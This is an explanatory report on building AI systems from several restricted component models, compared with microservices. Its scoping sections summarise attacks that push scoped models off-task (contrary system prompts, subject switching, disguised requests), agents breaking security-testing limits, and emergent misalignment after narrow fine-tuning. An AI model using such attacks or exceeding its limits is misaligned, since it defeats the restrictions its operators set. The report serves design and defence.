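# Building one AI system from several narrow models: restricted scope as a design strategy and the comparison with microservices

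## What composed AI systems and microservices are

A composed AI system is software in which two or more AI models, usually connected by ordinary code, produce one result. Each model has its own task, and the designers normally restrict it, for example by limiting what it can read or which tools it can use. The obvious alternative is to give the whole job to one general model. Composed systems closely resemble microservices, a style of software in which many small programs run separately and together do the work of one large program. Programmers debated how to divide a program into parts decades before language models existed, and some of their conclusions are relevant to dividing work among models.

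### Models, agents and composed systems

A *model*, in machine learning, is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from numbers (its parameters, or weights) that a training procedure has fitted to data, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. A *language model* produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its input text, the *prompt*, includes the developer's instructions, and the same trained model will do quite different jobs under different instructions. "Several models" can therefore mean several sets of weights or one set under several prompts. A *component model* is a trained model, called the *base model*, together with a particular task, inputs, permissions and output format. Several component models may share one base model.

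Every language model has a *context window*, a limit on how much text it can take in at once, and performance can decline well before that limit. In IBM's *When one AI model isn’t enough*, Eugene Vinitsky of New York University cites models that forget things or fail at the task as their input grows as a reason to pass parts of a job to helpers with dedicated roles.

A language model by itself only produces text. To look up an order or move money, it needs a *tool*, which is any software the model can call, such as a search engine, a database or a payment service. The simplest arrangement is function calling. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (Nowaczyk, 2025) explains that the model emits a structured payload (in effect, the name of a tool and the values to give it) and the tool executes it. The model doesn't access the database directly, so a developer can put checks between its output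 and the action. An *agent* is a system that pursues a goal over several steps by choosing what to do next, calling tools and using the results to choose again.

The *orchestrator*, which may be a plain program or another model, divides the work, calls the component models and combines their results. According to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026), orchestration code today typically coordinates sequences of model calls, document retrieval, verification passes, tool calls and conditional routing. Two patterns dominate in practice. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system fetches documents and adds them to the model's input. In prompt chaining, the developer specifies which prompt feeds which later step and what format each output must have. Willison's *Building effective agents* summarises several other patterns from a guide by the AI company Anthropic. In routing,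 a first call selects the model that will handle a request, so that easy requests go to a cheap one. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, a model divides the work.

Matei Zaharia and colleagues at Berkeley gave the general idea its usual name, "compound AI system", in 2024, and defined it as a system that tackles AI tasks with multiple interacting components. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2025) repeats this definition and adds that people use the term more or less interchangeably with "multi-agent system", "language model pipeline" and "language model program". The definition is broad enough to include one model with a search engine attached. A composed system is the narrower case with at least two component models.

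Lee and colleagues also give the idea a mathematical form, which is worth having because it makes plain what a component does and doesn't receive. They write the system as a directed graph in which each node is an operation, such as a model call or a tool call. Node $i$ computes

$$Y_i = f_i(X_i; \Theta_i),$$

where $X_i$ is its input, $Y_i$ its output and $\Theta_i$ its parameters. The parameters have a numerical part (weights, and settings such as the randomness of the output) and a textual part (the prompt). An edge from node $j$ to node $i$ is active only if a condition $c_{ji}(\tau)$ equals 1, where $\tau$ is the state of the run so far, and $X_i$ is simply the outputs of all nodes with an active edge into $i$, joined end to end. Two component models on the same base model have the same weights and differ in their prompts. And nothing from the rest of the system reaches a component during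 a run except through $X_i$.

In *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems*, Gravara, Stanisic and Nastic (2026) argue against using a single model, mainly because of cost and speed. Choosing one model fixes the accuracy, delay and price for every request, however easy it is. On 100 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they found that a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, solved 78%, while the rest needed models costing up to a hundred times as much per question. They also point out that a model's knowledge stops at its training data and that no model does exact computation reliably by itself. They propose building systems from models, ordinary algorithms and tools, with explicit control logic that determines which component handles an input, what context it gets and how the results combine. They describe eight patterns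 for doing so, including a router, a verifier that can send work back, and a guardrail that filters inputs and outputs independently of the model doing the task.

In the three case studies, the compound systems cut delay by up to 60% and cost by up to 71%, and came within 2.5 to 4 percentage points of the single models' accuracy. These results are decent evidence that dividing the work saves time and money, but they don't yet show that it makes the answers better.

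Systems with several models are already common, at least among the developers Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025). Of the deployed agents in the survey, 59% coordinated more than one model and 41% used a single one. In interviews, some teams explained that they sent simple subtasks to smaller models to save money, some needed speech as well as text, and some paired a chemistry model with a general one. At least one team kept old models running because its prompts and tests depended on their quirks, and a newer model broke the workflow. The figures date from 2025 and come from 86 systems, and the respondents probably lean towards the researchers' own professional networks, so Pan and colleagues warn against reading the figures as fixed estimates of prevalence. The survey question also concerned distinct models, so a system that runs one base model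 under four different prompts would presumably fall among the 41%, although it is a composed system for the purposes of this report.

### Monoliths, modules and microservices

Niranjan Balasubramanian, a computer scientist at Stony Brook University, told IBM that he expects systems development to move towards "AI as services". He tied the idea to modularity, the old principle that complex systems work better when they consist of smaller independent parts. Applying this principle is hard mainly because designers must decide where to divide the system.

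Programmers in 1972 already knew how to write a program as separate modules, and they expected this to shorten development time, make changes easier and let a person study the system one piece at a time. But Parnas complained in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) that textbooks gave no criterion for choosing the modules. He worked through a small example program that takes lines of text, forms every "circular shift" of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and prints all the shifts in alphabetical order.

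Most programmers would have divided the program by drawing a flowchart and making each step a module, with one module each to read the input, make the shifts, alphabetise and print, and a master routine to run them in order. Parnas compared this with a division in which one module stores the lines and every other module can access the text only by calling that module's functions, for instance to get a given character of a given word in a given line. Both versions work, and their finished machine code could even be identical.

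The two versions differ in how easily they can be changed. If the programmer decides to pack the characters into memory differently, every module in the flowchart version has to change, because they all read the same tables and depend on the format, while in the other version only the storage module changes. Parnas called the principle *information hiding*. The designer lists the decisions that are difficult or likely to change, and gives each one to a module that hides it from the rest. He concluded that it is "almost always incorrect" to start from a flowchart. He also acknowledged that modules that communicate only through functions call each other very often, which makes the program slower unless it is implemented with some care.

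The structure of the organisation that builds a system can also influence where the boundaries fall, regardless of engineering merit. In *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968), which Softpanorama's *Conway law* reprints, the programmer Melvin Conway argued that organisations produce designs that copy their own lines of communication. He reasoned that a group of people designs each part of a system, and two parts can exchange information only if their groups have agreed on how. The system's structure therefore matches the organisation's or is a simplified version of it. Conway described a research firm that put five people on one compiler (a program that translates source code for the machine) and three on another. The first compiler ran in five phases and the second in three.

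Conway advises arranging a design team according to who needs to talk to whom. This advice holds up even though he put his own "proof" in quotation marks and the compiler example is an anecdote. In *How Do Committees Invent? and Ironies of Automation*, Colyer highlights a point in Conway's article that people tend to forget, that the organisation also limits which designs anyone will consider.

The microservice style addressed both concerns in commercial software. In *Microservices*, the article that set out the style for a wide audience, Lewis and Fowler (2014) start from its opposite, the *monolith*, a program that developers build and deploy as a single unit. A monolith is a natural way to begin, and they don't claim that it always fails, but they argue that it is hard to change and scale. A small change anywhere means rebuilding and redeploying the whole program. If one function needs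 more computing power, the operator has to run more copies of everything. Over the years, the internal divisions also tend to blur, because only discipline keeps one part of the code from depending on another's internal details.

A *microservice* is a small program that performs one business function, runs in its own process and communicates with other services over a network. Its team can replace or upgrade it without redeploying the rest, provided the *contract*, the agreement about what the service accepts and returns, stays the same. Lewis and Fowler also prefer each service to manage its own database. The sales and support departments may both keep records of "customers" but mean slightly different things by the word, and separate databases let each department keep its own meaning. These databases can disagree for a while, so developers need a way to undo mistakes afterwards. A company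 applies Conway's observation deliberately by forming teams around business functions, each with all the skills its function needs, so that the boundaries between services follow the boundaries between teams.

Parnas's modules could be combined into one block of running code, but microservices stay separate while they run, which makes their boundaries harder to violate and also harder to move. Lewis and Fowler warned that getting the boundaries right is difficult, and that a wrong one is much harder to fix between services than inside a single program. If the parts don't fit together cleanly, the complexity only moves from inside the components to the connections between them, where it is less visible and harder to control. They thought it reasonable to suggest that a team should begin with a well-organised monolith and split it only when it becomes a problem. One of their examples of a middle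 course was the website of *The Guardian*, which had a monolith at its core and separate services for new features, such as temporary pages for a sporting event.

### A refund desk

Suppose a retailer automates its refunds with a system built from four component models and one piece of ordinary code. A customer writes that a kettle arrived last week with a cracked lid and that she wants a refund rather than a replacement.

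| Component | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Intake model | The customer's message | A structured request: order number, item, reason, remedy wanted |
| Policy model | The structured request, the order record, the refund policy | Eligible, not eligible, or refer to a member of staff |
| Payment model | The approved request and the record of the original payment | A proposed amount and payment method |
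| Payment code (not a model) | The proposal | A completed payment, or a refusal |
| Reply model | The decision and the result of the payment | A message to the customer |

A plain program acts as orchestrator and calls the components in order. The desk is a prompt chain with a branch. When the policy model returns "not eligible", the program skips the payment model and sends the case straight to the reply model. Only the payment code can move money. It might check that the proposed amount is no more than the customer paid and that the order has not already been refunded. Nowaczyk calls this kind of component an execution gateway, which validates the parameters of a proposed action and tests its preconditions before the action is carried out.

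Parnas would have doubted this layout because it follows the steps of a flowchart, which keeps some decisions within one model but spreads others across the whole desk. If the retailer extends its return period from 30 days to 60, only the policy model's instructions need to change, unless someone has also written "30 days" into the reply model's prompt. If the retailer starts offering store credit, the intake model needs a new kind of remedy, the policy model a new rule, the payment model a new method and the reply model new wording.

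The monolithic alternative is one general model that has every tool and can read the message, search the orders, consult the policy, request a payment and send the reply. One prompt describes the whole job, and the model selects each next step. When it decides on an amount, it still has the customer's own words in its context window. In the composed desk, the policy model gets four fields and never sees the message. If the customer mentioned that she had mended the lid herself and would be happy with half the price, the policy model learns this only if one of the fields can hold it. But the policy model cannot send an email or propose a payment, while the general model can do both at any point in the conversation.

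The retailer could use the same base model and the same payment code for both designs. The designs would still differ in how they divide the work and how they restrict each part, and some kinds of restriction are much firmer than others. Would the four restricted models make fewer wrong refunds than the one general model, and would the reduction justify the extra calls and the extra boundaries where information can be lost? And if each of the four can do only its own small piece of work, does it follow that the desk as a whole can only handle refunds?

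## Ways to restrict what a model may do

People call a model "narrow" when it has few abilities, when it declines to answer off-topic questions, or when it has no access to the payment system. A component model can have any one of these restrictions without the others. This section distinguishes six such restrictions, all of which could appear on the refund desk.

| Restriction | Example on the refund desk | What enforces it |
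|---|---|---|
| Ability | A small policy model that never learned to write software | The model's weights |
| Requests | The intake model declines to write a customer's cover letter | The model's training or instructions, or a gate in front of it |
| Information | The policy model never receives the customer's message | Code that assembles the input |
| Tools | The payment model can propose a refund but cannot make one | Code that holds the password to the payment service |
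| Outputs | The policy model can return only "eligible", "not eligible" or "refer" | Code that checks or constrains the output |
| Duration and memory | Each case starts with an empty context and ends after a fixed number of calls | Code that counts the calls and clears the context |

Ability depends entirely on the model, and the choice of which requests to answer mostly does too. Ordinary code can enforce the other four kinds of restriction. When a restriction depends on the model, it works only some of the time, and someone has to measure how often. Code enforces a restriction every time unless it has a bug, although the restriction may still be the wrong one.

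### Restrictions that code enforces

If the program never passes the customer's message to the policy model, the message can't influence that model directly. The usual failure is that the model gets too little information, as with the customer's offer to accept half the price. Some of the customer's text can still reach the policy model, because the "reason" field contains words that the intake model took from the message. If a customer writes "your manager has already approved this", the policy model may well receive that claim. Limiting the input also doesn't remove what a model learned in training. The policy model might apply a 30-day return period because many shops in its training data have one, regardless of this retailer's policy.

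A prompt can tell the payment model not to issue refunds, but this works only if the model follows the prompt. Withholding the password needed to issue refunds is a much firmer restriction. It can still fail if a permitted tool is broader than the task, such as an order-lookup tool that accepts any database command, including those that change records. It also doesn't prevent a permitted call with the wrong values. If a customer bought a kettle and a toaster and is owed a refund for the kettle, but the payment model proposes the price of the toaster, the payment code will accept the amount because it is less than she paid.

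Code can limit a model's outputs by discarding any answer that isn't on the allowed list, or by blocking any token that would break the format at each step of generation. Neither method checks whether the answer is right. If the policy model returns "eligible" for a kettle that the customer bought four years ago, the orchestrator receives a *schema-valid error*, an output in the agreed format whose content is wrong. These methods can constrain the reply model much less, because it has to write ordinary prose.

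A fresh context for every case prevents one customer's claims from influencing the next decision, but it also hides repeated claims by the same person, such as five kettles in one month. A short run does not guarantee good behaviour either. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) describes models that broke the constraints of a brief within six-turn conversations. The longest of these conversations filled 6.3% of the context window, so forgetting cannot explain the violations. The exact rates are uncertain because some of the apparent violations may have been reasonable adaptations to the latest request, and because other language models did the scoring.

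The tool-selection system that Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026) built in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection* combines limits on information, outputs and memory. The task is to choose which of a thousand or more tools a user's request needs. One model call splits the request into substeps. For each substep, a search program scores every tool description and keeps at most 15 candidates above a threshold. A further call sees only that substep and its candidates, and picks one. No call remembers any other. If $C_i$ is the candidate set for substep $i$ and $T$ is the set of tools chosen so far, the code then updates

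$$T \leftarrow T \cup (\{\mathrm{id}\} \cap C_i),$$

where $\mathrm{id}$ is the model's choice. A tool name that the model has invented is not in $C_i$ and simply drops out.

One drawback of these limits is that the model can't choose the right tool if the search program missed it. Extra candidates also distract the model, so raising the cap helps only up to a point. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the success rate rose until about 20 candidates and was no better at 30. The design also assumes that no substep needs the result of another, which is false for a refund desk, where the payment depends on the eligibility decision.

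### Training a model to refuse other work

Scoping means training or instructing a model to answer requests of one kind and refuse all others. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024), a study done at IBM, compared the main ways of doing this. Each model had an *accept set* of requests it should answer and a *reject set* it should refuse, usually with 2,048 prompts in each. Most of the prompts came from a public collection of tasks and covered sentiment analysis, toxic language detection, summarisation, text completion, story composition, dialogue, question answering and "program execution" (computing the result of a function described in words). The rest were school mathematics problems and general requests, such as recipes.

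They then measured three refusal rates on prompts that the models hadn't seen in training. The rate should be near zero for the kinds of task in the accept set, and near 100% both for the kinds in the reject set and for kinds in neither set, which are outside the training distribution. This last rate probably matters most in practice, because nobody can list every irrelevant request a customer might make.

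They tested these methods:

- A system prompt, which is an instruction that the developer places before the user's text. It told the model to answer only requests related to, say, sentiment analysis, and otherwise to respond "I cannot answer that." All the other methods kept this prompt.
- Supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. For accepted tasks the example was the correct answer, and for rejected tasks it was the refusal.
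- Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a form of preference training. The model sees pairs of answers and learns to favour the real answer for accepted tasks and the refusal for rejected ones.
- A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while it processes the text) and decides whether to accept the request. The model itself doesn't change.
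- Circuit Breakers, a training method that disrupts the model's internal states on unwanted requests. It has no connection with the circuit breakers of software engineering, which are pieces of code that stop calls to a failing service.
- Layering, which here means supervised fine-tuning followed by Circuit Breakers.

Circuit Breakers needs a little more explanation. Write $\mathrm{rep}(f_\theta(x))$ for the activations at chosen layers when a model with parameters $\theta$ processes the request $x$, and $\Delta$ for the change that training makes to the parameters. The method minimises a weighted sum of two terms:

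$$\mathcal{L}_a = \lVert \mathrm{rep}(f_\theta(x_a)) - \mathrm{rep}(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_a)) \rVert_2^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_r = \max\{0, \cos(\mathrm{rep}(f_\theta(x_r)), \mathrm{rep}(f_{\theta+\Delta}(x_r)))\}$$

The term $\mathcal{L}_a$ keeps the activations on an accepted request $x_a$ unchanged. The term $\mathcal{L}_r$ makes the activations on a rejected request $x_r$ orthogonal to the original ones, so the model can no longer produce a sensible answer.

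The clearest numbers come from Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, in two arrangements. In the first, the model should do six kinds of language task and reject program execution and mathematics. The second swaps the accepted and rejected tasks. Question answering and general requests are the unseen task types in both arrangements.

| Method | Language accepted: wrongly refused | Refused, seen kinds | Refused, unseen kinds | Maths and programs accepted: wrongly refused | Refused, seen kinds | Refused, unseen kinds |
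|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10% | 70% | 42% | 16% | 33% | 28% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1% | 95% | 28% | 0% | 99% | 52% |
| DPO | 1% | 100% | 54% | 1% | 100% | 78% |
| Probe | 19% | 100% | 91% | 4% | 100% | 93% |
| Circuit Breakers | 10% | 100% | 79% | 16% | 100% | 96% |
| Fine-tuning, then Circuit Breakers | 7% | 100% | 54% | 26% | 100% | 64% |

The system prompt alone let through most of the unseen requests in both arrangements and turned away some legitimate ones. Every kind of training fixed the problem for the kinds of request in the reject set. But in one arrangement, supervised fine-tuning refused only 28% of requests outside that set, compared with 42% for the prompt alone. The reject set there contained only mathematics and program execution, so the model had presumably learned to refuse those two things rather than everything outside its job.

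Yunis and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning works best when the reject set is diverse and Circuit Breakers when it isn't, and they generally recommend starting with fine-tuning and a probe. Their experiments with sentiment analysis support this. The results in the table are less favorable to fine-tuning, which refused only 52% of the unseen requests even with six kinds of rejected task, against 96% for Circuit Breakers. But fine-tuning also raised the model's average score on the accepted language tasks from 0.25 to 0.46, while Circuit Breakers left it unchanged. Results vary a lot between categories, so small differences between the averages in the table don't mean much.

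Most of the methods worked with as few as 128 examples, and the team could restrict a model to a task as narrow as summarizing news. Circuit Breakers was hard to tune because a slightly different number of training steps could change the results drastically. Its "refusals" are also often strings of repeated tokens, which the researchers needed a special rule to detect. Without a similar rule, the orchestrator on the refund desk would pass this gibberish to the next component.

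A system prompt isn't enough to restrict a model, because it changes neither the model's weights nor its abilities, and the model processes it in the same stream of text as the user's request. Irrelevant or hostile text can therefore lead the model away from the instruction. Yunis and colleagues tested attacks in which the user could edit only the request, for example by adding a contrary system prompt, by starting with a legitimate exchange and then switching subject, or by having another model rewrite the request until it worked. The prompted and fine-tuned versions did poorly. Circuit Breakers and the probe resisted the attacks better, although the probe also rejected legitimate work, and no method was close to perfect. The researchers found that fine-tuning and DPO changed the activations only towards the end of the input, while Circuit Breakers changed them throughout, which they suggest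 explains the difference in robustness.

### Scoping in newer models

The IBM experiments used models with at most 8 billion parameters and a one-line prompt that named a category. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested prompting more fairly. It covered 20 open and six commercial models, with prompts for 21 assistants, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, rules for resisting manipulation, a standard refusal, and examples.

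The plain off-topic requests were factual exam questions. To make the disguised ones, a language model rewrote each exam question so that it looked like normal business for the assistant but still needed the same answer. For example, a customer at the refund desk might ask the assistant to solve an equation that supposedly determines her refund. The English results for some of the models were as follows.

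| Model | Accepts in-scope requests | Refuses plain off-topic requests | Refuses disguised ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

So a good prompt restricted a leading 2025 model quite well, at least against these attacks. But designers of composed systems often choose small, cheap models for the components, and most of those did much worse. Agents are also less likely to follow written limits that keep them from reaching their goal. In *ScopeBench* (2026), Caldwell, Harley and colleagues gave eight more recent models security-testing tasks that they could complete only by breaking the limits. The models stayed within the limits in 34% to 87% of runs.

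Lei and colleagues also tested how one failure affects the next request. They let a model acting as a human-resources assistant answer a disguised question, then immediately asked it another. Llama-3.3's refusal rate for such questions fell from 69% to 3%. This is a good reason to clear a component's memory between requests, since a customer who gets past the intake model once would otherwise find the next attempt much easier.

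Two simple changes to the prompt helped most models. One added a sentence after the user's text that told the model to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. This raised Llama-3.3's refusals of disguised requests from 4% to 85%, and it still accepted 98% of legitimate ones. But the same sentence cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of legitimate requests from 74% to 37%. The other change asked the model to restate the request in its shortest form before responding, which raised GPT-5's refusals of disguised requests from 63% to 75%. The intake model on the refund desk does something similar when it reduces a message to four fields, and there the code ensures that later models receive only those fields.

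A designer can also put a gate in front of the model. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (Shaheen and Mendelson, 2026) proposes a gate that learns only from in-scope examples, whereas the IBM probe needed examples of requests to reject. The gate uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that translates a layer's activations into a long list of features, few of which are active at once. It keeps the ten strongest features in each layer, counts how often feature $i$ in one layer precedes feature $j$ in the next across the in-scope examples, and turns the counts into probabilities $p(j \mid i)$. For a new request, the gate averages $-\log p(j \mid i)$ over every pair of strong features in neighbouring layers. A high average means that the request takes an unusual path through the model compared with the in-scope examples.

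In tests with two small Gemma-2 models, the gate was competitive with a strong existing method on several sets of requests that differed in topic but not in style. With the smaller model, it did badly on a dataset that sorts requests into 150 very specific intentions, many of which activated the same features. Separating a retailer's refund requests from its exchange requests would be closer to this harder case.

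Another option is *steering*, in which the developer adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it runs to make refusal more likely. *Steering to Say No* (2026) applies this to models that also read images, and reports that they refused out-of-scope questions while still answering in-scope ones. Lei and colleagues had less success with steering. On Ministral 8B, the refusal rate for disguised requests rose from 0% to 6% for a bank assistant and to 39% for a medical scheduler.

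### Reducing the model's abilities

A scoped model that refuses to write software may still be able to write it. A model that lacks the ability would be more strongly restricted. To build one, a developer can in principle train a small model on one task from the start, *distil* a larger model by training a small one to imitate its outputs, or *prune* a trained model by deleting parts of it. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark found obstacles to each method in *On the creation of narrow AI* (2025).

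Training only on the narrow task can fail if the task builds on simpler skills. One experiment showed this with an artificial problem about strings of bits. In each of four simple tasks, the network had to tell whether the number of ones among four particular bits was even or odd. In the composite task, it had to do the same for all sixteen bits together. When the training data included the simple tasks, 27 of 40 networks learned the composite task within two billion examples, and most of those needed fewer than 200 million. When the data contained only the composite task, none of the 40 learned it. A network that has already learned the simple tasks can combine their four answers, which is much easier than working out sixteen bits from scratch.

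This is an existence proof, and Michaud and colleagues don't claim much more for it. They call the problem fairly contrived and point out that self-driving cars don't need to train on a broad corpus of text. Still, the result gives one possible reason why general models are so good at particular jobs. Deciding refunds, for example, surely depends on a lot of general reading comprehension.

Pruning has a different problem, that a network doesn't usually keep each skill in its own place. To decide what to delete, the researchers scored each group of parameters $g$ (a neuron with its connections, say) by how much its removal changes the average error on the narrow task:

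$$s_g = \left| \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(x;\theta),y) - L(f(x;\theta^*_g),y)\right] \right|.$$

Here $L$ is the error on input $x$ with correct answer $y$, and $\theta^*_g$ is the set of parameters after removing $g$. They then deleted the lowest-scoring groups. In toy networks that had learned two families of bit tasks, they often couldn't delete one family cleanly. After heavy pruning to keep only the wanted family, a little retraining could bring back part of the unwanted one. Extra training with a penalty that pushes whole groups of weights towards zero stopped the unwanted tasks from coming back in these networks.

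For a more realistic test, the researchers specialised Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, in Python code. Pruning it and then retraining it briefly took much less data than distillation or training from scratch to reach the same performance. Once the model had been retrained, deleting random parts worked about as well as deleting the lowest-scoring parts, so apparently there was no distinct set of "Python neurons". The researchers call their preference for pruning tentative, and they tested the language models only on Python. The pruned models are smaller, but nobody has shown that they lost their other abilities, which a safety argument would require.

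Many developers care more about getting one job done cheaply than about removing abilities. Zhou and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for the tool-selection task. The models first learned from worked examples written by Llama-4-Maverick, a much larger model that could see the correct tools. They were then trained with reinforcement learning, where the selecting call received a reward of 1 for picking exactly the right tool and 0 otherwise. The planning call received a higher reward when its substeps led the search program to rank the right tools highly.

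A request counted as a success only if the final set contained every required tool and no others. The 8-billion-parameter model succeeded on 41.5% of requests and the smallest model on 37.6%. Llama-4-Maverick, with 402 billion parameters, succeeded on 30.6% with the best of four prompting methods and on 10.1% in the workflow that the small models used.

The comparison is between trained small models and a larger model from April 2025, Maverick, that was only prompted, so it mainly shows the value of training. The small models also beat Maverick on three other collections of tools without retraining. On TaskBench, where tasks from unfamiliar fields each need several tools, they scored 72.8% to Maverick's 80.6%. Zhou and colleagues think the planning step needs some knowledge of the field, which suggests a specialised component can fail when the business around it changes.

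Specialising a model doesn't necessarily restrict its abilities. Nothing in this training recipe removes what the Qwen3 models could already do. Their small size limits them, and the code limits what they see and return, but the tool selector could presumably still write a passable poem if prompted directly.

### Hard cases for the definition

A large general model instructed to "decide only whether this refund is eligible" can count as a component model, but how restricted it is depends on what it could do if it ignored the instruction completely. On the refund desk, the worst the policy model could then do is return the wrong one of three values, because code controls everything else about it. It is therefore a properly restricted component, even though its base model can do almost anything. If the same model could see the whole conversation, use every tool and write any output, the instruction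 would be its only restriction, and the evidence on scoping gives a rough idea of how often that would fail. I would still call it a component model if it had a definite place in a larger system, but a weakly restricted one.

A *mixture-of-experts* model sounds like a composed system and isn't one. In certain layers of such a model there are many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that selects a few of them for each token. If $S(x)$ is the selection for an internal input $x$, the layer computes

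$$y = \sum_{i \in S(x)} g_i(x)\,E_i(x),$$

where $E_i$ is an expert and $g_i$ is the weight that the router gives it. Nobody assigns the experts their subjects. Training adjusts the router and the experts together, and whatever division of labour comes out need not match anything that a person would name, such as "refund policy". The experts exchange vectors of numbers rather than documents with an agreed meaning, and they have no permissions of their own. A developer can't give one expert the payment password and withhold it from another.

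A mixture-of-experts network is one model, and it can serve as a monolith or as a single component. In the tool-selection study, Llama-4-Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model, was both the planner and the selector under different prompts. The prompts, rather than the model's experts, divided it into two component models.

Fine-tuning causes a more serious difficulty, because training on a narrow task doesn't always have a narrow effect. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to write insecure code, and the models then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, describe the misalignment as broad but uneven, since some questions bring it out far more than others. They compared the model's activations before and after the narrow training and found that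 they had shifted in moderately to highly similar directions on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. *RefusalGuard* (2026) includes tests in which ordinary fine-tuning on medical exam questions weakened a Llama model's refusals of dangerous requests. That is a smaller change than emergent misalignment, but it is more likely to affect a normal business, which would fine-tune on its own harmless records.

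Suppose the retailer fine-tunes two of its component models on past refund cases. The policy model can still return only three values, so a broad change in its behaviour could cost the retailer money but couldn't produce text that a customer would read. The reply model writes freely to customers, and tests that contain only refund cases would probably miss a change in how it handles other subjects, so the retailer should also test it on requests unrelated to refunds before deployment.

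## Where the comparison with microservices holds and where it fails

If component models are similar enough to microservices, their designers can reuse years of engineering practice. Davis (2026) argues that they are in *What agentic AI borrowed from microservices (and made worse)*. She expects small agents to bring the benefits of small services, such as independent changes, clear ownership and less damage from a failure. She offers no measurements, and the article appears on the website of Temporal, which sells software for running long workflows. Most properties related to running and organising the parts do carry over to component models, but the comparison is much weaker for the meaning and correctness of what the parts exchange.

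### One function and one vocabulary

Each component of the refund desk has one business function, as a microservice should. It doesn't matter that the model behind it may be enormous. In *Just Enough Microservices* (O'Reilly), Sam Newman, who advises companies on microservices, calls size one of the least interesting things about them. He comes closest to a useful measure when he cites another expert's goal of "as small an interface as possible". The policy model has a very small interface because it can return only three answers.

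Unlike a model, a service can do only what its code provides for. A service that calculates tax can't apologise to a customer, because nobody wrote code for that. The reply model can interpret the refund policy and make promises, even though its job is only to report a decision. Suppose it tells an angry customer that the shop will refund her postage as well. No component approved this and the promise never reaches the payment code, but the customer now has it in writing. Taking tools away from the reply model wouldn't prevent this, since the promise is only text. The retailer could use ordinary code to write the sentence stating the decision and the amount, but someone would still have to check the rest of the message for promises.

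An early test also suggests that giving each model one job doesn't by itself get more work done. In Microsoft's *MicroAgents* (2024), the engineer Chris Rickman compared a single agent with a group of five specialised agents under a manager. Both had to book a four-night trip to Hawaii from a deliberately vague request, with eight relevant functions and twelve irrelevant ones. Both designs completed 80% to 85% of attempts, and both sometimes left the trip out of the calendar. The single agent sometimes failed to book a return flight, but it benefited from keeping all the context in one place. The test was informal and used GPT-4 Turbo, a model several generations old. Rickman doesn't give the number of attempts, so a moderate advantage for either design could easily have gone unnoticed.

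Microservices usually have a restricted vocabulary as well. The idea comes from domain-driven design, Eric Evans's approach to building software around the concepts of a business. A *bounded context* is a part of a system where each term has one consistent meaning. In *Bounded Context*, Fowler (2014) recalls an electricity company where "meter" could mean the grid's connection to a location, its connection to a customer, or the physical device. People can handle this ambiguity in conversation, but programs can't. Evans proposes letting each context keep its own meaning for a term and mapping between those meanings explicitly.

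"Refund" causes similar trouble on the refund desk. For the payment model, it means the reversal of a card charge. For the policy model, it is one of several remedies, and a customer may use the word for store credit. Each prompt can define the word for its own component, which is probably the most useful idea designers of composed systems can take from microservices. In a conference talk, *The Curse of Unbounded Contexts*, Troy (2026) recommended bounded contexts to engineers who use language models, partly to keep the goals of different conversations from getting mixed up. Fowler, who attended the talk, wrote in *Fragments* (2026) that language models may make domain-driven design even more important. These are opinions from experienced practitioners, and neither reports a test.

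The contexts don't have to follow the company's departments. Verraes (2025) argues in *No, Your Domains and Bounded Contexts Don’t Map 1 on 1* that they are a design choice and can differ from the business domains for many good reasons. The retailer could reasonably give eligibility and payment to one component even if separate departments handle them.

### Meaning at the boundary

Giving each component a clear vocabulary doesn't settle what the messages between components mean. Evans (2016), in *DDD & Microservices*, welcomed microservices because they give each context a concrete boundary, but he warned that very interesting material lies outside the services. He proposed an "interchange context", a separate vocabulary for messages that doesn't have to match any service's internal vocabulary. As O'Reilly's *Context Mapping* explains, two bounded contexts use different languages by definition,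 so designers have to decide which language the messages use.

Designers of composed systems can easily skip this decision, because a language model accepts almost any text. Rickman calls natural language a durable and elastic interface. Davis argues that interface changes cause less trouble among agents than among services, because a language model can adapt to slightly mismatched inputs. This seems right for format changes. If the intake team renames the field "order_no" to "order_id", a conventional program may crash, while the policy model will probably carry on correctly. But if the "amount" field used to include tax and now excludes it, the payment model will also carry on, and the customer will get too little, with no crash to alert anyone.

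*Arbiter* (Mason, 2026) examines the system prompts of three coding agents and gives examples of conflicts that trigger no warning. The longest prompt, for Anthropic's Claude Code, had 1,490 lines and contained four direct contradictions. One part required the model always to use a to-do list tool, while the instructions for committing code prohibited it. Mason argues that a model resolves such conflicts silently, in whatever way its training favours, and so can't be relied on to detect them. In Google's Gemini CLI, whose prompt is assembled from separate modules, he found defects where the modules met, including one that could lose data when the system compressed a long conversation. Google separately reported and patched a symptom of this defect.

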